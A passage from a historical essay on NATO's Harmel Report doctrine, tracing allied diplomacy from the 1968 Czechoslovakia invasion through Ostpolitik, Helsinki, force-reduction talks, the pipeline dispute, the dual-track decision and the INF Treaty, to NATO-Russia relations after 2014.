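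Some Americans thought this response too mild. Kaplan reports that General Lyman Lemnitzer, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, worried that the allies had accepted the invasion too calmly. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, asked the November meeting to warn Moscow specifically against aggression towards Yugoslavia, Austria or Finland, but the other allies refused. Washington had also been alarmed about Romania, where US intelligence services thought they saw threatening Soviet troop movements, but the British found nothing suspicious. On 19 November, three days after the meeting, Dutch intelligence reported that 150,000 troops would invade Romania at four in the morning on 23 November, but no invasion took place.

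Lemnitzer was right that Moscow suffered little diplomatically for the invasion. It is less clear what a stronger response would have achieved, since the allies were not going to fight for Prague and a long boycott would not have removed the Soviet garrison. Mastny judges NATO's response calm, reasonable and in the end effective. The invasion also removed most of the worry that members would leave the alliance in 1969, when they would first have the right to do so. At the November meeting, the French foreign minister renewed de Gaulle's conditional promise to stay.

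### The list of 1969

The allies met in Washington in April 1969 and again described their dual task as defending the West and seeking "a stable peace with the East" (text reprinted in Hansard, 1969). They also began deciding what to negotiate.

The allies still disagreed about the Soviet Union. That month their policy planners met for four days at Airlie House in Virginia. According to the chairman's report, *Atlantic Policy Advisory Group* (Kastl, 1969), some planners thought the Soviet leaders would keep full party control at the expense of reform. Others thought economic reform inevitable, and some of them expected it to lead to a freer society. The planners did not resolve this, but someone suggested that it might be wiser to involve the Soviet Union from the beginning, because Moscow had taken earlier Western overtures to Eastern Europe as attempts to weaken its position there.

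In July the Council asked a committee of senior officials for a list of subjects, and they delivered it that autumn. NATO's *List of Issues for Possible Negotiation with the East* has three categories:

- Category A contains subjects that might suit early negotiation. They include a renunciation of force, notice of military manoeuvres and exchanges of observers, force reductions, Berlin, relations between the two German states, and uncontroversial matters like tourism and oceanography.
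- Category B contains subjects that needed more study, such as a ban on manoeuvres near borders, a freeze on nuclear weapons and existing force levels, and East Germany's relations with other countries.
- Category C contains subjects already under negotiation elsewhere, including a complete ban on nuclear tests.

The officials gave the history of each subject, its attractions for each side and an estimate of whether the two sides could agree. One subject was renouncing force, on which Bonn had been offering to exchange declarations with Eastern governments since 1966. The officials thought an exchange might reduce the East's "almost pathological" suspicion of West Germany and test Soviet sincerity. They also thought it might lull Western voters into supporting unilateral arms cuts, and that Moscow would try to use it to win recognition for East Germany. They concluded that this was a matter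 for Bonn, with full allied support.

The chairman submitted the list on his own responsibility, much as the rapporteurs had done with their reports in 1967, so it bound no government. Yet it was the most thorough follow-up the allies had done. A West German diplomat going to Moscow knew in advance the hopes and fears of fourteen other governments. By December 1969 the ministers were writing of "an era of negotiation" in a declaration that Hansard also reprints.

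Agreements over the next six years covered many of the subjects in Category A. The list did not necessarily produce those agreements, because the officials had mostly collected what governments already wanted.

### Ostpolitik and Berlin

Jamie Shea, a NATO official writing for the Atlantic Council, credits the Harmel Report with a great deal of what followed. He calls it the "connective tissue" of Western détente and says that it made NATO the hub for coordinating the various negotiations. He grants that Willy Brandt's Ostpolitik and President Nixon's own pursuit of détente were great forces too. The main political agreements were these:

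| Date | Agreement | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 1970 | Treaty of Moscow | West Germany and the Soviet Union | Both renounce force and treat Europe's existing borders as inviolable |
| 7 December 1970 | Treaty of Warsaw | West Germany and Poland | West Germany accepts Poland's western border on the Oder and Neisse rivers |
| 3 September 1971 | Four-power agreement on Berlin | United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Moscow guarantees civilian traffic to West Berlin; the Western powers confirm that the city is not part of West Germany |
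| 21 December 1972 | Basic Treaty | West Germany and East Germany | The two states establish official relations, without full diplomatic recognition by Bonn |
| 1 August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | Thirty-three European states, the United States and Canada | Principles for relations between states, economic cooperation, and human contacts |

Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, and the three West German treaties were his policy. He went further than the allies had agreed to go. The officials had written in the 1969 list that Bonn must reject any clause that could lead to indirect recognition of East Germany. Before the end of October, Brandt was speaking publicly of two states in Germany, and three years later his government signed a treaty with East Germany.

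The Harmel Report gave Brandt a way to defend Ostpolitik. Lemnitzer had qualms about the policy, and Kaplan thinks Washington might have opposed it if the Vietnam War had not made good relations with the allies so valuable. Brandt could answer such doubts by pointing out that all fifteen allies had asked each member to play its full part in improving relations with the East. Kaplan gives the report too much credit, however, when he calls Ostpolitik a by-product of West Germany's decision to play down reunification during the Harmel negotiations. Bonn had opened relations with Romania in January 1967, before the drafting began, and Brandt had his own reasons for wanting to continue.

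The allies also gave Brandt something to bargain with. Moscow wanted a conference on European security, and Brandt wanted a settlement between the two German states before he attended one. Hakkarainen's *A State of Peace in Europe* quotes his later explanation that a wedding is not much use to one partner if the other fails to turn up. West Germany's threat to stay away would not have worked alone, because Moscow could have managed without Bonn if France, Italy and Britain had attended. The allies therefore made a satisfactory outcome on Berlin a condition for multilateral talks about the conference. They held to this condition through 1971, though they argued about what counted as satisfactory.

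The four powers negotiated the Berlin agreement in close contact with Bonn. The other eleven allies had no seat at the talks, as paragraph 11 of the Harmel Report had implied. Moscow used the same tactic in reverse, refusing to bring the agreement into force until the West German parliament had approved the treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland. The parliament approved them in May 1972, which opened the way to the conference.

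Soviet interests also changed in these years. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border, which Mastny says made Moscow more accommodating towards its own allies. The trouble in Asia also gave Moscow an obvious reason to want calm in Europe. Without that interest, neither Brandt's diplomacy nor NATO's solidarity would have achieved much.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) began as an Eastern proposal, which Soviet leaders hoped would confirm the borders of 1945. The West Germans resisted the idea until the last weeks of the Harmel exercise in 1967. Kaplan writes that the Harmel Report inspired the conference, but it would be more accurate to say that consultation among the allies changed what the conference was about.

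In the years before 1973, NATO's members added to the agenda. They wanted notice of military manoeuvres, which had been on their list since 1969, and freer movement of people and information. The Final Act contains weaker versions of both, along with a commitment to respect human rights. It also contains the statement on borders that Moscow wanted, but it is a political declaration, not a treaty.

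Much of the Western negotiating at the conference took place outside NATO. The nine members of the European Community had begun to coordinate their foreign policies, and they often agreed on a position before discussing it with the Americans, whose leaders cared much less about the conference. Hakkarainen argues that Bonn took an early lead in Western preparations and played a decisive role in the negotiations, and that Ostpolitik and the CSCE were parts of one process from the start. He also traces the dispute over the sentence that concerned Bonn most, including the placing of its commas. The sentence allowed states to change their borders peacefully and by agreement, and without it the Final Act might have ruled out German reunification.

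Shea's metaphor suits the CSCE fairly well. Years of joint preparation in NATO made it harder for Moscow to get the declaration on borders without making concessions in return, although NATO did not invent the conference or run the Western side of it.

### Force reductions and Senator Mansfield

The allies first proposed mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR) in 1968, so the idea did not originate with Brandt or Nixon. They repeated the proposal in 1969 and again in Rome in NATO's *Declaration on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* (1970). Moscow showed little interest for three years, but during that time the offer became useful in Washington.

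Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, had long complained that the United States kept too many troops in Europe. In May 1971 he introduced an amendment to halve them, and Time's *The New Attack on Presidential Power* reported that it alarmed the White House more than anything else Congress was doing. Nixon had already told the allies that, if they made a similar effort, he would keep American forces at their current strength unless the East made reciprocal cuts. The American documents collected in *MBFR and the Conference on European Security* include a December 1970 memorandum in which his secretary of state, William Rogers, reported that the allies had received this with "universal appreciation".

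The administration made the argument the allies had agreed on in Reykjavik, that Moscow would have no reason to withdraw any of its troops if the Senate withdrew half of the American ones without getting anything in return. The planners at Airlie House had heard the same point in 1969. It became much more persuasive a few days before the vote, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, called in a Tbilisi speech for NATO to open negotiations. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, said he shared Mansfield's frustration, but in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record he called it "highly irresponsible" to cut forces just as the Soviets offered to negotiate. According to the Congressional Record, a senator who had previously backed Mansfield on troop levels told the Senate that cuts negotiated by both alliances were now more promising.

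On 19 May the Senate rejected the amendment by 61 votes to 36 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 53*, 1971). It would have barred funds for keeping more than 150,000 military personnel in Europe after the end of the year. Thirteen senators would have had to change sides for it to pass. A press report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1971) concluded that Brezhnev had unwittingly helped Nixon, because many senators thought it foolish to give the Kremlin something for nothing.

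The vote was a weaker endorsement of NATO's policy than the margin suggests. Earlier that day Charles Mathias, a Republican, had offered a substitute that called only for negotiations on mutual reductions. It lost by 24 votes to 73, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 50* (1971), so most senators were not voting for talks as such. An Associated Press analysis in the Michigan Daily's *Europe policy change favored* (1971) counted some 60 senators who had voted for at least one proposal to require or urge a troop cut. Many of them still wanted fewer troops in Europe, but the prospect of talks gave them a respectable reason to wait. Nixon might have won without the prospect of talks, though probably by a smaller margin.

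The force reduction talks opened in Vienna in October 1973 and ended in February 1989 without a treaty. France did not take part. The Warsaw Pact had more soldiers in Central Europe, so NATO wanted it to make larger cuts until both sides reached the same level. Moscow preferred cuts that kept the existing ratio. The two sides also disagreed about how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. Shea points out that negotiators later drew on the talks for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, but by then the political situation had changed completely.

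MBFR fits Shea's larger claim least well. It came most directly from the Harmel Report, NATO's own committees designed it, and the allies negotiated from common positions throughout, yet it achieved the least of all the negotiations. The treaties that changed Europe came from governments with something of their own to trade, such as West German acceptance of the Polish border. Still, while the talks lasted, a government that wanted to bring its troops home had to explain why it was giving up a bargaining chip.

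### Over the allies' heads

In their October 1968 report, NATO's ambassadors noted that Moscow was interested in détente mainly as an arrangement with the United States, based on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They expected Moscow to welcome talks on strategic weapons. Lyndon Johnson was keen on talks too. When the Soviet ambassador came to tell him about the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Johnson kept returning to his hopes for a summit in Moscow.

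Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, took this much further. Kaplan describes their aim as tying the Soviet Union into a balance of power, whereas the allies had named a European settlement as their ultimate purpose. Washington did consult its allies on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in late 1969. The 1969 list includes SALT as a subject for discussion in NATO, and Shea says the allies were actively involved. But the Americans and the Soviets did the negotiating, and Kissinger often worked through a private channel that even the State Department did not know about.

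Consultation gave the allies little protection when a superpower preferred secrecy, as the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War showed. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in Washington on 22 June 1973. Brezhnev had first proposed that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other, which would have ruined flexible response because that strategy relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first. Kissinger weakened the proposal over about a year, with secret help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow. In the final text, the two governments agreed to act to avoid nuclear war with each other or anyone else, and to consult urgently if one seemed likely. They also stated that the agreement did not affect their obligations to allies.

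Most of the allies learned of the agreement on nuclear war only shortly before it was signed. According to NATO (1973), Iceland's foreign minister told his colleagues that year that their three main topics were the CSCE, force reductions and the "Year of Europe", an American plan to renew the Atlantic partnership. The agreement was not among them. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained of a superpower "condominium", and other Europeans wondered whether Washington would now consult Moscow in a crisis before consulting them.

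Kissinger could reply that he had protected the allies' interests by turning a dangerous proposal into a mostly harmless one. He had a good case based on the text, but the allies had to take his word for it. All fifteen members had promised one another "frank and timely consultations" in 1967 to prevent this. The Harmel Report gave the allies no remedy when the United States broke that promise. Brosio had already feared a bargain between the superpowers while he chaired the Harmel exercise. In a new declaration on Atlantic relations in June 1974, the allies again resolved to strengthen the practice of frank and timely consultation.

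## Why did the allies keep the doctrine when détente collapsed?

Détente weakened soon after the Helsinki Final Act. From about 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the United States. In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and two years later Poland's Communist government declared martial law. By the end of 1983 new American missiles were arriving in Europe and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks about them. The following spring NATO's sixteen members reaffirmed the Harmel Report.

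### What was Moscow doing?

The SS-20 replaced two ageing missiles, so it could have been routine modernisation, or it could have been meant to frighten West Europeans away from the United States. Karl Kaiser, a West German foreign policy expert quoted in Time's *The Alliance* in 1983, thought it had probably begun as modernisation. After seeing how fiercely the West argued about it, he was "reasonably sure" that Moscow now had wider purposes for it.

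European officials had noticed before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that East and West meant different things by détente. CVCE's *The different perceptions of détente by the main protagonists of the CSCE* (1979) summarises a confidential report in which a working group compared the two meanings and discussed how Moscow used the word for propaganda.

The invasion of Afghanistan divided the allies more openly. President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Within about six months, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had each travelled to meet Leonid Brezhnev. Many officials in Washington saw the invasion as part of a worldwide Soviet advance. West European governments also condemned it, but they were more inclined to treat it as a regional crisis. They also had more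 to lose at home if détente ended, since it had brought West Germans family visits and a quieter Berlin.

After General Jaruzelski imposed martial law in Poland on 13 December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and wanted to punish it. In talking points on Poland in the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting*, American officials described the allies as moving in the right direction, "although slowly and unevenly". They thought the West's main leverage was economic and would work only if the alliance was united, but Reagan's first large economic measure divided it.

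### The Siberian gas pipeline

The Soviet Union was planning a 3,000-mile pipeline from the Urengoi field in Siberia to Western Europe. It would carry another 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year, tripling Soviet gas exports to the region. Western Europe and Japan would supply pipe, compressors and credit. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the quarrel that followed.

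Washington wanted its allies to give up the project. It argued that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis, and that the sales would earn the Soviets perhaps $11.1 billion a year in foreign currency by the mid-1980s, which they could spend on Western technology. It proposed American coal and more nuclear power as substitutes, and said that if the Europeans insisted on buying the gas, they should at least arrange emergency supplies from elsewhere.

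The Europeans had three main reasons to refuse. They wanted to depend less on OPEC oil, and Soviet gas would add another source of energy. Equipment orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might come to $10–15 billion, at a time when their steel and machinery firms badly needed work. Many of them also thought that trade would make relations with the East steadier. West Germany said it had almost complete back-up supplies in case of a cut-off, though the other buyers did not yet have them. RFE/RL, drawing on the Norwegian scholar Ole Gunnar Austvik, concludes that neither of the alternatives the Americans proposed, American coal and Norwegian gas, was really available. Reagan had also lifted Carter's grain embargo in April 1981, so American farmers could sell to the Soviet Union while he asked Europeans to give up their own trade.

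On 30 December 1981 Reagan banned American sales of equipment for transporting and refining Soviet oil and gas. This stopped General Electric from exporting the patented rotors that the European compressors needed, but a French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make them under licence. In June 1982, less than two weeks after a summit with the main allies at Versailles, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American licences, including Alsthom-Atlantique. The French foreign minister, quoted in Shagina's *A tale of two pipelines*, accused the United States of "economic warfare on her allies". French, British, Italian and West German companies defied the ban, and the US government barred them from buying American oil and gas equipment.

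George Shultz, who became secretary of state that summer, negotiated a way out of the sanctions dispute. The minutes of the National Security Council (1982) for 9 November show why his colleagues were ready to accept it. Shultz said the sanctions had delayed the pipeline and focused the allies' attention, but the Soviets would eventually finish it, and sanctions still in force then would look like a failure. The commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, feared that Alsthom-Atlantique would take General Electric's customers. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted to suspend the June measures but keep those of December until the allies made firm commitments. He said that, apart from one promise about gas contracts, Shultz's deal was "an agreement to consider an agreement".

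Reagan announced the deal in a radio address on 13 November and lifted both sets of sanctions (Reagan Library, 1982). Under the deal, the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied Western alternatives. They would also tighten controls on strategic exports and try to harmonise their export credits. When a reporter asked Reagan whether he had "caved in to the Europeans", he denied it (Reagan Library, 1982). In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1982) had already called the agreement "more effective than our pipe line sanctions".

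The reporter was right about the pipeline, because the Europeans kept their existing contracts and the gas flowed. Washington got a serious discussion of trade and security, which it had failed to get at two earlier summits, but it wanted much more. In the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 66* (1982), Reagan sought a promise that the allies would buy no Soviet gas beyond what they had contracted for from the pipeline's first strand. By December 1983 NATO's ministers had agreed only on the principles that trade should be commercially sound, create no dependence on the Soviet Union and add nothing to Soviet military strength.

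The Harmel Report did little to prevent this quarrel. Europeans saw the pipeline as détente in practice, while Weinberger thought it would help pay for the forces that NATO had to deter. A government could defend either view from the 1967 text, which set no limit on trade. The allies ended the dispute much as they had in 1967, by ordering studies instead of settling the disagreement. They also argued again about national freedom of action, but this time the Americans worried that the phrase "common approach" might stop them from acting alone.

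### The dual-track decision

The allies had agreed on their response to the SS-20 two weeks before the invasion of Afghanistan. In the dual-track decision of 12 December 1979, every member except France supported a plan to put 572 American missiles in Europe. West Germany would host all 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the 464 slower cruise missiles would be divided among West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The first missiles would not be ready until late 1983. Until then, the United States would offer to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union, and the allies would review their needs in light of any results.

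This was the Harmel formula applied to a single weapons problem. The planned missiles gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, and the offer of talks gave European voters a reason to accept the missiles. The two commitments had quite different forms, however:

| | Harmel Report, 1967 | Dual-track decision, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | East-West relations as a whole | One class of nuclear missiles |
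| Military commitment | "A suitable military capability" | 572 missiles |
| Deadline | None | Late 1983 |
| If diplomacy fails | Not stated | Deployment goes ahead |
| If diplomacy succeeds | The allies continue both tasks | The allies deploy fewer missiles, or none |

The deadline made it hard for governments to put off the decision indefinitely, whereas the force reduction talks in Vienna had no deadline and had already dragged on for six years. But protesters could also organise around a known date, and Moscow had four years to try to sway Western voters before it had to make a serious offer. After 1968 each ally could adjust its policy quietly, but in 1983 the governments that had agreed to take missiles had to say yes or no in public. Richard Burt, a senior American diplomat, told Time that the allies were in "a grand debate over the very essence of the Atlantic Alliance".

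The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981, almost two years after the decision. A Belgian parliamentary report containing a briefing by the foreign minister gives two reasons for the delay (Smet, 1984, *Budget du Ministère des Affaires étrangères, du Commerce extérieur*). Moscow had refused to talk until NATO cancelled its decision, and the new Reagan administration wanted to review its arms control policy first.

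Reagan had proposed the "zero option" twelve days earlier, on 18 November. The United States would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. Moscow proposed that each side cut its medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe to 300 by the end of 1990, with British and French forces counted on the American side. In the summer of 1982, the two chief negotiators tried an informal compromise that became known as the "walk in the woods". Each side would have had 75 missile launchers, ballistic for the Soviet Union and cruise for the United States, so NATO would have given up the Pershings. According to the Belgian account, Moscow rejected the compromise entirely, and Washington had reservations about parts of it.

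In March 1983 the United States offered to accept any equal number of warheads, counted worldwide. The last Soviet offer, in October, would have allowed the Soviet Union about 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe and the United States no missiles there. The West German parliament voted for deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet delegation left Geneva the next day.

The European allies had no seat at the Geneva talks, but they had more influence over them than over the secret American-Soviet diplomacy of 1973. A Special Consultative Group, which they had set up with the dual-track decision, followed the talks throughout. The Belgian minister credited the Europeans with the zero option, the March 1983 offer and three further American proposals that September. He had good reason to stress European influence because he had to defend the missile deployment at home, but the group did give the allies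 a regular chance to object before Washington acted.

### The Tindemans Initiative

On 8 December 1983, two weeks after the Soviet walkout, Leo Tindemans, then Belgium's foreign minister, proposed that NATO make a thorough study of East-West relations. He explicitly based the proposal on the Harmel Report, citing paragraph 5 on the two tasks, paragraph 7 on consultation, and paragraphs 16 and 17, in which the ministers of 1967 had ordered further work without setting an end date. He could therefore present the study as a continuation of that work.

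Smet records that Tindemans feared some allies would now regard the missile problem as settled and approach Moscow on their own, without preparation. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, was already touring capitals with a peace plan. Americans, West Germans and Scandinavians had very different views of the Soviet Union, and Tindemans thought joint discussion might bring them somewhat closer. The allies had spent four years consulting about missiles, and he wanted a similar effort on détente.

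Tindemans also argued that Western democracies had no alternative to détente. Communist governments could sustain confrontation indefinitely and even benefit from it, because it helped them enforce discipline and demand sacrifices. West European voters would soon refuse to support it, and the alliance would split. A long confrontation would also make the Soviet Union feel more encircled and so more dangerous. But he didn't want a return to the 1970s. He thought the West had been too idealistic and had expected too much of détente, and he included the Harmel Report's optimism among the disappointed hopes.

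The ministers approved the study the next day, though they changed its emphasis. Tindemans had asked for a doctrine of détente, but in their communiqué the ministers ordered an "appraisal of East-West relations" to bring about "a more constructive East-West dialogue". Footnotes to the communiqué recorded several disagreements. Greece stated separate views on the Soviet concept of security, on Moscow's responsibility for the state of international relations, and on trade. Denmark and Greece reserved their positions on the paragraph about the missiles. Spain, which was reviewing its membership, reserved its position on the whole text. Such footnotes let a government dissent on one point without vetoing the rest.

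NATO's ambassadors worked on the appraisal from January to May 1984, helped by a change of mood in Washington. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, but in January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech. Two days later Shultz talked with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, for more than five hours in Stockholm. The allies still had trouble agreeing on what to do next. *Problems related to security and disarmament*, an Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs memorandum of 29 May 1984, blamed the difficulty of reopening nuclear talks on disagreement within NATO as well as on Soviet intransigence.

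Two days later the ministers issued the Washington Statement on East-West Relations, which confirmed "the continuing validity of the balanced approach contained in the Harmel Report". The ministers again called the two tasks complementary, arguing that dialogue could succeed only if each side felt secure and that "military strength alone cannot guarantee a peaceful future". They listed the Berlin agreement, better relations between the two German states, the first strategic arms agreements and the Helsinki Final Act as results of the policy. They also repeated the offer to resume nuclear talks at any time without preconditions.

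The wording shows where the allies' agreement was weak. In 1984 the ministers paired defence with "dialogue and cooperation", where in 1967 they had paired it with "a policy of détente". They used the word détente only once, in the phrase "genuine detente", for something still to be achieved. Tindemans had wanted an objective look at the West's own mistakes, but the ministers blamed the Soviet Union for a massive arms build-up, for failing to match Western restraint and for "a relentless campaign to breach the solidarity of the Alliance".

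This was close to the agreed finding on Soviet conduct that the Harmel Report had avoided, and Greece and Spain reserved their positions on that paragraph. Greece also objected to the one on nuclear talks. No ally reserved its position on the paragraph reaffirming the Harmel Report. Seventeen years after the report, the allies still found it easier to agree on defence and détente than on Soviet conduct. That December, NATO ministers wrote that the principles of the Washington Statement "continue to guide the Alliance".

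### Did the formula keep public support?

The historian Susan Colbourn finds in *Debating détente* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2020) that the allies disagreed about détente throughout the review. She argues that the Harmel formula lasted partly because it helped governments keep enough public support for NATO.

Governments certainly thought they needed the help. Law & Liberty's *Europe's Nuclear Discontent*, a review of Colbourn's later book on the missiles, says that millions of people protested against them. The countries due to take missiles saw some of the largest demonstrations in their history. Belgium was one of them, and its foreign minister argued openly that voters would not tolerate a long confrontation. His initiative is good evidence for Colbourn's explanation, at least as an account of what ministers believed.

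The evidence on what voters believed is more mixed. Surveys in the early 1980s generally found large majorities for staying in NATO, even in countries where more people opposed the new missiles than supported them. Support for the missiles depended heavily on how the question was worded, and tended to rise when it mentioned the SS-20s or said that NATO would deploy only if talks failed. This roughly fits Colbourn's argument, since people were readier to accept the weapons when they came with an offer to negotiate.

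Election results provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Helmut Kohl in West Germany and Margaret Thatcher in Britain both won in 1983 while supporting deployment, but voters were also concerned about the economy and other issues. The formula did not keep everyone's support. Schmidt's own Social Democrats turned against the missiles after losing power, the Dutch government put off its decision until 1985, and the Danish parliament obliged its ministers to dissent from NATO's missile policy.

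The Harmel formula probably influenced governments more than it persuaded the public. The evidence above does not show that the report itself changed people's minds. Few protesters can have read it, and support for NATO might have stayed high without it, since most West Europeans still wanted American protection. Leaders' reassurances don't seem to have done much either. American officials who followed foreign opinion found it generally unchanged after the summits of June 1982. But the allies had promised to seek agreement as well as to arm, so critics could ask for proof that they were trying, and Washington's offers in Geneva were partly an answer. Colbourn concludes that public pressure can shape arms control, but with few guarantees about how.

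Public opinion also cannot explain why France reaffirmed the doctrine, since France had no American missiles to host and a much weaker protest movement. A simpler explanation, which applies to every member, is that replacing the doctrine would have required sixteen governments to agree on something else, and in 1984 they could not agree on a description of Soviet behaviour. Keeping it required little compromise, because Reagan could cite it to support his arms build-up and the Danes could cite it to support their objections to his missiles.

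### The treaty of 1987

Moscow agreed in January 1985 to return to nuclear talks, with the American missiles still in place. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, a history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, opens with Reagan receiving the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at the White House on 8 December 1987. The two leaders signed the treaty that day. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

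Supporters of the dual-track decision see the INF Treaty as its vindication. They can point to the Soviet offer of October 1983, which would have let Moscow keep about 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe if the United States did not deploy its missiles there. Four years later, with the Pershings in West Germany, Moscow agreed to keep none. It had also agreed to resume talks two months before Gorbachev took power, so his election can't explain its return to the talks.

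But deployment alone had not changed the Soviet terms, since Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same missiles and conceded very little. Gorbachev stopped insisting on compensation for British and French forces, accepted inspectors on Soviet soil, and in February 1987 agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from Reagan's plans for missile defence. He wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race and improve relations with the West, and in December 1988 he announced large cuts in Soviet conventional forces without asking for anything in return. He might therefore have withdrawn some SS-20s even without NATO's deployment.

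The negotiations before 1983 failed, but they produced a proposal that Reagan could hardly reject later, because he had made it himself. Most likely, deployment gave the West something to trade, the earlier talks supplied the basic terms, and Gorbachev decided to accept them. Without Gorbachev, both sides would probably have kept their missiles for some years, but he would have had less reason to give up every SS-20, including those in Asia, if the West had not deployed its own missiles.

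The treaty also exposed a conflict inside the dual-track decision. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* describes a paradox in which governments had declared the missiles necessary in 1979 but lacked the political will to rule out trading them all away. If the missiles were only an answer to the SS-20, giving up both was an excellent deal. But some officials had wanted them whatever Moscow did, because flexible response needed weapons in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. These officials thought the success of the talks weakened NATO's defence. They had little chance of stopping the treaty, since their governments had spent years telling voters that they preferred an agreement to the missiles.

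## What became of the doctrine after the Cold War?

By the summer of 1990, the allies were close to achieving much of the political settlement they had called their ultimate purpose. The Berlin Wall had opened the previous November, Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and the two German states were negotiating their union. NATO's leaders met in London that July to decide what to do with the alliance as its adversary disappeared.

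### From adversary to partner

NATO's *Declaration on a transformed North Atlantic Alliance* (1990) proposed a joint statement with the Warsaw Pact that the two sides were "no longer adversaries". It invited Mikhail Gorbachev to address the North Atlantic Council and asked the Eastern governments to set up regular diplomatic contacts with NATO. It also kept the defence half of the formula, since the allies would retain a smaller mix of nuclear and conventional forces and make nuclear weapons "truly weapons of last resort". Germany united inside NATO that October, on better terms than Bonn had dared to ask for in 1967.

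The leaders gave the highest priority to a treaty on conventional forces, which the Vienna talks had failed to produce in fifteen years. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It set equal limits on the two alliances' tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, the treaty ended the Soviet Union's overwhelming advantage in numbers. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, credits it with helping to destroy more than 70,000 weapons, though some estimates are nearer 50,000. By Kydd's standard, giving up so many weapons was far better evidence of Soviet intentions than any speech.

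A year later, in *The Alliance's Strategic Concept* (1991), NATO's leaders wrote that events had fulfilled "a number of objectives set out in the Harmel Report". They now described their policy as dialogue, cooperation and collective defence, and argued that the allies needed military strength to pursue the first two "with confidence". In the 1999 edition, NATO's leaders claimed that the alliance had played an indispensable role in ending the Cold War peacefully by "combining defence with dialogue". This self-assessment left out Gorbachev and the protesters in Leipzig and Prague.

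The formula had changed more than these texts suggest. In 1967 détente was a way of dealing with an adversary, but in 1991 the allies wrote that NATO did not consider itself anyone's adversary. Partnership replaced détente as the second task, and defence, the first, lost most of its urgency.

NATO's plans to admit former members of the Warsaw Pact soon strained the partnership. Moscow objected, and the allies sought an agreement that would make enlargement easier for it to accept. The two sides' *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (1997) set up a Permanent Joint Council, in which neither would have a veto over the other. The allies stated that they had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons on the territory of new members. They also said that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" they would rely on reinforcements rather than on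 "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". They did not define "substantial", and nobody could know how long that security environment would last.

Russia walked out of the Permanent Joint Council in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Relations recovered after the attacks of September 2001, and in a joint declaration (NATO, 2002) the two sides replaced the old body with a NATO-Russia Council that would decide by consensus. NATO describes the new council's members as equal partners, unlike in the earlier "NATO+1" format, in which Russia had faced the allies as a bloc. The declaration lists nine areas for cooperation, from terrorism to rescue at sea, but does not mention NATO's enlargement. In 1967 the allies had wanted détente so that East and West could solve the disputes between them, whereas the new council worked mainly on subjects that were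 not in dispute.

The disputes the council left aside weakened the CFE Treaty. In 1999 its members agreed on a new version with national limits instead of limits for two blocs, one of which no longer existed. Graef explains that NATO's members refused to ratify it unless Russia first withdrew its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped implementing the original treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended it the same day. Graef attributes the treaty's failure to the two sides' larger failure to agree on Russia's status and role in Europe.

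In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would become members, but gave no date. Russia went to war with Georgia that August. NATO suspended meetings of the NATO-Russia Council but resumed them within a year, and in 2010 its leaders called for "a true strategic partnership" with Russia.

### After Crimea

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. On 1 April NATO's foreign ministers suspended all practical civilian and military cooperation with Russia. They kept the NATO-Russia Council open for talks at the level of ambassadors and above, but it did not meet between June 2014 and the spring of 2016. Berlin Policy Journal's *Useful Principles*, a defence of the Harmel approach written before the July 2018 summit, reports that the council met five more times after its return in 2016. Its members argued about Ukraine, briefed one another on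 military exercises and discussed air safety over the Baltic, on which a group of experts then made recommendations. NATO's senior commanders had also restored some contact with the chief of the Russian general staff.

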